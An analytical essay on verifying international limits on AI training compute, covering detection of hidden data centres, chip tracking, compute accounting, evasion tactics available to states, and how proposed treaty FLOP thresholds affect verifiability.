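The classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, but four sites are too few to establish that small data centres are undetectable. Even if the classifier could find half of all small sites, it would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

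Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites, and the perfect score means little without it. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one large site in eight on average would find them all about 7 per cent of the time. With 200, that would be practically impossible. They also omit the false-alarm rate, which determines whether anyone could use the classifier on a whole country. They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that deliberate concealment could hide larger ones. They think nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

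A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more computing power each year as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that an H100, with its share of the server and network, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts supports about 6,800 of them. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in its catalogue, Colossus 2 in Memphis, uses newer chips to provide the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s from 1,246 megawatts. At that ratio, 10 megawatts supports the equivalent of about 11,800 H100s.

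#### Electricity records

A utility's records may reveal a data centre even in an ordinary-looking building, because its power demand is high and steady, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and warned that the true number was probably higher. Inspectors could check a list of that length, but they would also have to check smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

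Pilz and Heim's estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres for sites above 0.1 megawatts. Supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges can also use that much power around the clock, and a 100-chip site could go unnoticed among the millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers in the United States.

The inspector also needs the utility's help, which is a problem if the government hiding the site controls the utility. A utility's records cover only the power it supplies, so a site that generates its own will not appear in them.

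### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers have worried that a government could hide chips from satellites and inspectors by putting them on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model there. Existing cables could deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and seawater makes cooling easy. The main obstacle is maintenance, because many faults in such clusters require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

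Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed would try to hide a data centre underwater, and that hidden sites on land are much more likely. Outsiders would have trouble detecting an underwater site in operation. Its heat would rarely be noticeable at the surface. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the country's territorial waters, and the hum of the site's transformers would resemble that of a wind farm or pumping station.

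Construction is easier to notice. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables, and satellites can track both the ships and the shipyards. But this only works if someone is watching at the time, and if the site is finished before an agreement begins, inspectors can observe only repairs. Construction on land is also visible, because builders clear ground, pour foundations and connect power lines, so inspectors might learn more from old satellite images taken during construction than from new ones.

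### Suppliers and informants

A large cluster needs network switches, transformers, generators and cooling units as well as chips. One published design for 8,192 chips uses 292 switches. Suppliers' records might show deliveries of this equipment to an address with no declared data centre. An order for 100 chips is far less revealing, because they would fill only about 13 standard servers, which a university department might buy.

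People who build or run a hidden site may also report it. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Reports are also less likely at small sites, where fewer people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent with 200 people, 18 per cent with 20 and 5 per cent with five. Nobody knows the true rate, which must depend heavily on how dangerous it is to speak and whether the informant has somewhere safe to go.

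Informants have exposed hidden nuclear sites. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. Analysts in Washington then knew where to look, and they published satellite images of the site that December. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003.

### A thousand false leads

Without such a tip, the inspector has to search many buildings that have nothing to hide. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to be of interest, five of which are hidden data centres. A classifier finds four of the five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

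99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false leads.

Only about one flagged building in 250 is a real site. If each visit takes a team two days, ten teams need about 200 days to visit every flagged building, and they still miss the fifth site because it wasn't flagged. The government would also have to let foreign inspectors into a thousand innocent factories, hospitals and warehouses, and it would probably object long before the inspections were finished.

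A second source of evidence can shorten the list. If electricity records also gave false alarms for 1 per cent of innocent buildings, and those errors were unrelated to the classifier's, only about ten false leads would remain. But the errors are probably related, although Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellite images and power records as independent. A cold store could cause a false alarm in both, because it has large cooling units and uses power all night. If the electricity records wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the innocent buildings that the classifier had flagged, 200 false leads would remain. An informant's report or a supplier's invoice is more likely to be independent, because neither depends on what the building looks like or how much power it uses.

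### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips over searching for hidden data centres. Almost any large building could hide a data centre, but very few factories can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' sites could record every chip as it leaves the factory and check it again at each handover until it reaches a declared data centre.

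The size of a hidden site matters much less when tracking chips. An inspector who can't tell a 100-chip site from a supermarket can still notice that 100 chips on a delivery list never arrived. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of an agreement, because no new chips could reach those sites afterwards. A secret chip factory could still supply them, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible for now and expect it would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

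Tracking can't account for chips that left the factory before it began. If the world's stock doubled every year, today's estimated 20 million H100-equivalents would be an eighth of the total after three years. Those that had not worn out could still do as much work as before, and AI chips generally last several years. Tracking also depends on chipmakers' cooperation. If China did not join the agreement, inspectors could not count the chips leaving its factories and would have to rely on estimates and satellite images.

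The two methods work better together. A chip count can show how many chips are missing but not where they are. Suppose the records show that 10,000 chips vanished after reaching a port whose surrounding region has 5,000 of the 100,000 buildings. If the inspector searched only that region, the same classifier would produce about 50 false leads instead of 1,000. The inspector would also know that the chips need about 10 megawatts if they are all in one place, though a smuggler might have divided them among a hundred small sites.

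Evidence from buildings can also expose a false chip count. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that senators asked Nvidia's CEO about, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Sales records alone would have listed Megaspeed as the owner of every chip it ordered, and inspectors visiting its data centres without those records would have found nothing unusual. If inspectors later found the missing chips elsewhere, the device IDs could show which order they came from.

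## Testing the claim that no forbidden training run took place

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and at the end of the year a member country declares that nobody there has carried one out. An inspector can test this claim only indirectly, by trying to account for all the country's chips and nearly all their working time. If she succeeds, she has shown that the country did not have enough computing capacity left for a banned run.

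### Four premises

The argument below adapts the framework of Baker and colleagues, who separate checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work.

| Premise | Main evidence | What licence records add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The inspector knows of every relevant chip. | Factory and sales records, site searches, informants | A list of covered chips, but no others |
| 2. She knows how much work those chips could have done. | Chip counts, speed tests, running time, power use | An upper limit on the licensed work |
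| 3. She has verified the work they did. | Re-execution, signed workload records, network limits | Almost nothing |
| 4. The unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden run. | Subtraction, using the first three | Only what they add to premise 2 |

If all four premises are true, the country's declaration is true. "Relevant" chips include any abroad that the country's developers could rent.

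Licence records help mainly with the second premise, and only to a limited extent. One of Petrie's example licences covers at most 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 17,000 of them. A country that runs 100,000 chips all year uses 5.4 million licences. The register alone could rule out the run only if the issuer had granted fewer than 17,000 licences, which would leave the chips idle for more than 99 per cent of the year. If the country uses its chips more than this, the inspector has to find out what they were used for.

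### Accounting for 100,000 chips

According to Scher and Thiergart, the aim of compute accounting is to show that the operations, or chip-hours, left unverified are too few for a violation.

Suppose the 100,000 chips each have an assumed peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40 per cent of it. In 30 days they do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The forbidden run is about a tenth of the month's work, so an inspector who has verified 90 per cent of that work has still not ruled it out. But the declaration covers a whole year, in which the chips do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forbidden run is only 0.8 per cent of that total, so she has to account for more than 99.2 per cent of it. In a country with a million chips, she has to account for more than 99.92 per cent.

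An inspector can look for false log entries by checking a random sample. If false entries covered 0.8 per cent of the logged work, about 380 random checks, weighted by the size of each job, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But sampling the log cannot find a run that the operator left out of it. The only trace of such a run is a gap between the logged work and the chips' capacity.

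To measure the gap between what the chips could have computed and what she has verified, the verifier has to know the chips' capacity. If she assumes that they could have run at their peak all month, she gets 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if she has verified every operation the chips performed, about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP will seem to be missing, enough for fifteen forbidden runs, so an honest operator would fail this test every month.

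In general, when all the real work is in the log and verified,

apparent gap = peak capacity × (assumed utilisation − actual utilisation),

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. A more realistic assumption of 50 per cent still leaves an apparent gap of 2.6 × 10²⁵ for the month. To bring the gap below 10²⁵, she has to know the average utilisation to within about four percentage points for a month, or a third of a point for a year. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. They also mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. A 1 per cent error in the year's total would be 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the forbidden run.

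If inspectors assume low utilisation, they are less likely to falsely accuse honest operators, but a cheat could run the declared work more efficiently than assumed and use the time saved for undeclared training. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors assume high efficiency and help operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. This might narrow the gap between assumed and actual efficiency to a few percentage points, but none of the methods they describe seems close to narrowing it to a third of a point.

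### Calculations that chips repeat

Counting operations directly, instead of estimating them from utilisation, raises another problem because the count includes repeated calculations. When a chip works backwards through the model to adjust the weights, it needs intermediate results from the forward calculation. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again.

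Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator may be honest, because many people count only the unique operations that the model requires. If the same ratio applied to all the work of the 100,000 chips, the operator would declare only 6.9 × 10²⁵ of the 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations performed in a month, and the other 3.5 × 10²⁵ would be repeats.

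If the inspector accepts repeated calculations as an explanation, a cheat can store the intermediate results, skip the repeats and use the third of the chips' capacity this frees for a forbidden run. Rerunning the declared training won't expose this, since it produces the same model either way.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to do the accounting:

- The inspector credits each declared job with the chip-hours that an efficient operator would have needed. Repeats then earn no credit, but she has to estimate the best achievable utilisation.
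- She estimates the operations performed from physical measurements and limits how many repeats the operator may claim. The strictest version bans repeats, which would make training much less efficient but cost little in inference, where chips rarely repeat calculations.
- She checks that each chip-hour has the power use or data traffic expected of a job she has verified. This avoids counting operations, but an operator might compress the declared job into fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern.

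None of these is ready to use. Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps for a persistent gap: a request for clarification, a focused investigation with more samples, access to more sensitive records and, in an extreme case, a temporary shutdown. This is a sensible way to treat an honest operator, but it means that an unexplained gap only starts an inquiry and doesn't establish whether a forbidden run took place.

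### Chips that could not have taken part

The inspector can avoid much of this accounting if she can show that some chips could not have taken part in the forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart distinguish an affirmative claim, that the chips did some other particular job, from a negative claim, that they could not have joined a large training run. Testing a negative claim doesn't require adding up the declared work, so repeated calculations don't matter.

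The proposal to restrict the cables between groups of 128 chips would help support the claim that no forbidden training run took place. At peak speed for a whole year, one such group could perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 8 × 10²⁴ in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are below the 10²⁵ threshold. If 90,000 of the country's 100,000 chips were in isolated groups, the inspector would have to account only for the other 10,000. Those chips perform about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, so she could leave almost 8 per cent of their work unexplained, compared with 0.8 per cent if she had to account for all 100,000.

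This is probably the most practical way to support the third premise with existing equipment, but whether it works depends on the threshold. A group of 128 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight months at 40 per cent of peak, so the same cables would not enforce a limit ten times lower. The method also works only if the groups cannot train together over slow links.

### Large runs in small pieces

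An inspector with a complete log can still be misled about the size of a run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that reports 80 per cent inference and 20 per cent training when the whole site is working on one large training run. Re-execution or power measurements might expose that lie. A developer could also declare consecutive parts of one training run as several unrelated runs. Two runs of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP are each below the limit, but if the second starts from the first one's weights, the finished model took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

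The inspector needs each model's history to detect this. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording the computation behind it. When another chip uses that result, its guarantee processor adds the new computation to the record. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights gives the total computation behind the finished model, provided shared work is counted only once.

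A developer might try to reset the compute total by taking weights out of the system and bringing them back disguised as training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this FLOP "laundering" and proposes that the log include the amount and hash of all data brought in from outside. The log would be small, about 30 megabytes for a million sources. The inspector would still have to tell ordinary text from disguised weights. A licence register would not help, because the chips use the same number of licences whether the runs are related or not.

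### Whether hidden chips decide the question

The argument so far depends on the inspector knowing about every chip. If the country has another 10,000 hidden chips, they could complete the forbidden run in about 29 days. About 800 could complete it in a year, and they would draw roughly one megawatt, well below the size at which aerial searches become reliable.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the success of verification depends on finding hidden capacity. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding chips that have already escaped control. If monitoring fails at a known site, the authorities can cut its power, and if tracking of new chips fails, they can halt production at a handful of factories, but they have no similar fallback for a hidden site because they must find it before they can shut it down.

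According to Baker and colleagues, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on the route least likely to be detected, because a rational cheat will choose that route. Suppose an inspector would catch a falsified log 95 per cent of the time and a hidden site 30 per cent of the time. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent does nothing to deter a government that can build the hidden site. The improvement would matter if that site were too expensive, or if the government already had trouble buying chips.

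The cheat could also split the run, with half on known chips and half on 400 hidden ones. Each half would be below 10²⁵, so an inspector who compared each remainder separately with the limit would miss the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a lower limit for each part of the search, such as half the overall limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten admit limits besides the thin evidence on detection. They do not analyse legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would follow a detected violation. They also assume that the policies for the other two problems work. They do not recommend concentrating research on hidden sites, since progress may be easier elsewhere.

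Much of the argument depends on the assumption about monitored chips. Cutting the power is reliable, but a country will not accept a year without AI just because its accounts don't balance. If its chips keep running, the inspector has to account for 99.2 per cent of their work, and no published method comes close to that for 100,000 unrestricted chips. A country with that many chips running may find it easier to cheat with them than with hidden ones. Hidden capacity becomes decisive once the known chips are isolated, switched off or closely supervised.

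#### More ways to be caught

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about detection. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, external sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover every part of the argument, including the search for hidden chips. They caution that someone could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that nobody knows how well the other three would work if the accomplices stayed loyal.

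Suppose, purely for illustration, that a site search has a 30 per cent chance of finding the hidden chips, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have 40 per cent each. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 75 per cent.

But a government that tells very few people about the site makes both leaks and discovery by intelligence agencies less likely. If whistleblowers and intelligence agencies always succeed or fail together, the chance of detection drops to 58 per cent. Either figure might deter a government that would lose a great deal if caught, but the inspector could not conclude from either that no run took place.

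Hiding a site involves more kinds of people than falsifying a log, including builders, suppliers, guards and accountants. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send staff to an office that the inspectors control, with visits of equal length for everyone, so that nobody can tell who reported something. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for inspections. Under it, inspectors may visit any site at short notice and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever invoked this provision, so it is a legal precedent but doesn't show how well such inspections work in practice.

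Scher also concedes that AI research leaves fewer physical traces than earlier weapons programmes did and that clusters of about eight H100s are effectively undetectable. Clusters that small matter less for the claim about 10²⁵ FLOP, since eight chips would need about a century to perform that much computation, but they matter a great deal for a ban on research because they are enough to test many new ideas.

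Consolidating chips at monitored sites changes what the inspector has to prove. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside such sites. An inspector who found 800 chips in an unmonitored warehouse would have found a violation, even if the owner had erased every record of what they computed. Consolidation also removes many innocent explanations for missing chips. It cannot reveal a cluster that its owner never declared, and the paper stresses that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Eight hundred hidden chips can complete the run in a year whether they are 1 per cent of the country's stock or 0.01 per cent.

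### Thresholds in proposed treaties

How hard the accounting and the search are depends on where the treaty sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that specify a limit. They are Scher and colleagues' draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last two columns of the table assume that each chip runs all year at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

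| Proposal | Bans training above | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Share of 100,000 chips' yearly work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.08% |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.8% |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 80% |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 80% |

If training runs above 10²⁷ operations are forbidden, the inspector has a good chance of proving that none took place, because a cheat would need most of the known chips or a hidden site drawing about 80 megawatts. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the inspector would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the known chips' work and be able to find a hidden site with only 80 chips.

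Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and a limit set too high could be disastrous. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the limit would have banned both. The higher limits are easier to verify but allow much more capable models.

The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. One permitted, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit in about six months. The limit on cluster size makes a 10²⁴ FLOP run impractically slow, at about five years, but doesn't prevent one that exceeds 10²³ FLOP.

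Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in the format used, whichever is higher. This prevents a developer from doing more operations in a lower-precision format and reporting fewer. But an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a run that uses them can reach the limit with about half as many chips in the same time. The inspector has to allow for that when estimating capacity.

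*A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 of the example chips, and *Keep the Future Human* limits it to 10²⁰, or about 100,000 chips. A cap on how much computing power anyone may own would be easier to verify than a limit on training because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the inspector would have to find and count the chips but would not need to know what they computed.

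### When the same model takes less computing

A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. If the treaty's members kept the old threshold, the inspector might still prove the declaration true, but a country could build the model while staying under the threshold.

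If they lower the threshold to keep pace, every premise becomes harder to support. After three years, about 30 hidden chips could do a forbidden run in a year, so the inspector would have to look for something the size of a few servers. Consumer processors might become relevant, which would greatly enlarge the list of chips. Her estimate of capacity would have to be 27 times as precise, leaving an unexplained remainder of no more than 0.03 per cent of the work of 100,000 chips. She would also have to verify many jobs that had been too small to matter.

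The computation needed for training also falls unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress in one step. In an emergency, their draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately for 30 days, but inspectors could not acquire better methods that quickly. The draft also restricts research to slow the fall, but that research could be done on the small clusters that Scher and colleagues describe as undetectable.

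Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model, weakens the argument in a different way. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are safe. Distributed training undermines the first condition, and greater efficiency undermines the second. The 800 hidden chips could be spread over 50 clusters of 16. Connecting the clusters would break the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, but each would look like a permitted cluster.

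Training across distant sites also weakens the inspector's third and fourth premises. Network limits no longer prove that a group of chips worked alone, and small remainders at many sites, possibly in several countries, could add up to one run. Ansari cites reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ limit. It is uncertain whether the method can keep up with the largest models.

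Scher and colleagues propose limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed, because common forms of distributed training require each site to hold a full copy of the model. *The Closing Window* suggests that a memory limit might be enough. If it is not, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, or rely on intelligence agencies. Lowering the permitted size would make monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled operator could disguise the traffic.

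Ansari thinks the strongest sceptical argument is Mueller's, that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling the whole computing infrastructure. This argument is overstated for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because reaching that limit would still take tens of thousands of advanced chips running for a year. The argument is much harder to answer for a limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, and see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while others prepare defences.

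### A claim that licensing supports well

Suppose the treaty's members order a pause, and the country declares that 10,000 listed chips did no work after 1 June. To test this claim, the inspector needs a working licence check on those chips and proof that they had no allowance left. She no longer needs to find other chips, verify past jobs or estimate utilisation.

With Petrie's security blocks, she could watch the operator cut the power on 1 June, which erases every allowance. If the issuer signs nothing more, the chips cannot work. With the firmware design, she would also have to make sure the operator had no saved licences.

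If the licence check can withstand tampering, she doesn't need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart make the same point about secure hardware controls in general. If she has access to the site, she can confirm the pause by measuring the site's power supply and checking for generators. Neither check reveals the operator's code or data.

If an inspector had found an unexplained gap of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in May, such a pause would stop any forbidden run still in progress on the listed chips. She would still have to investigate whether the operator had already finished one.
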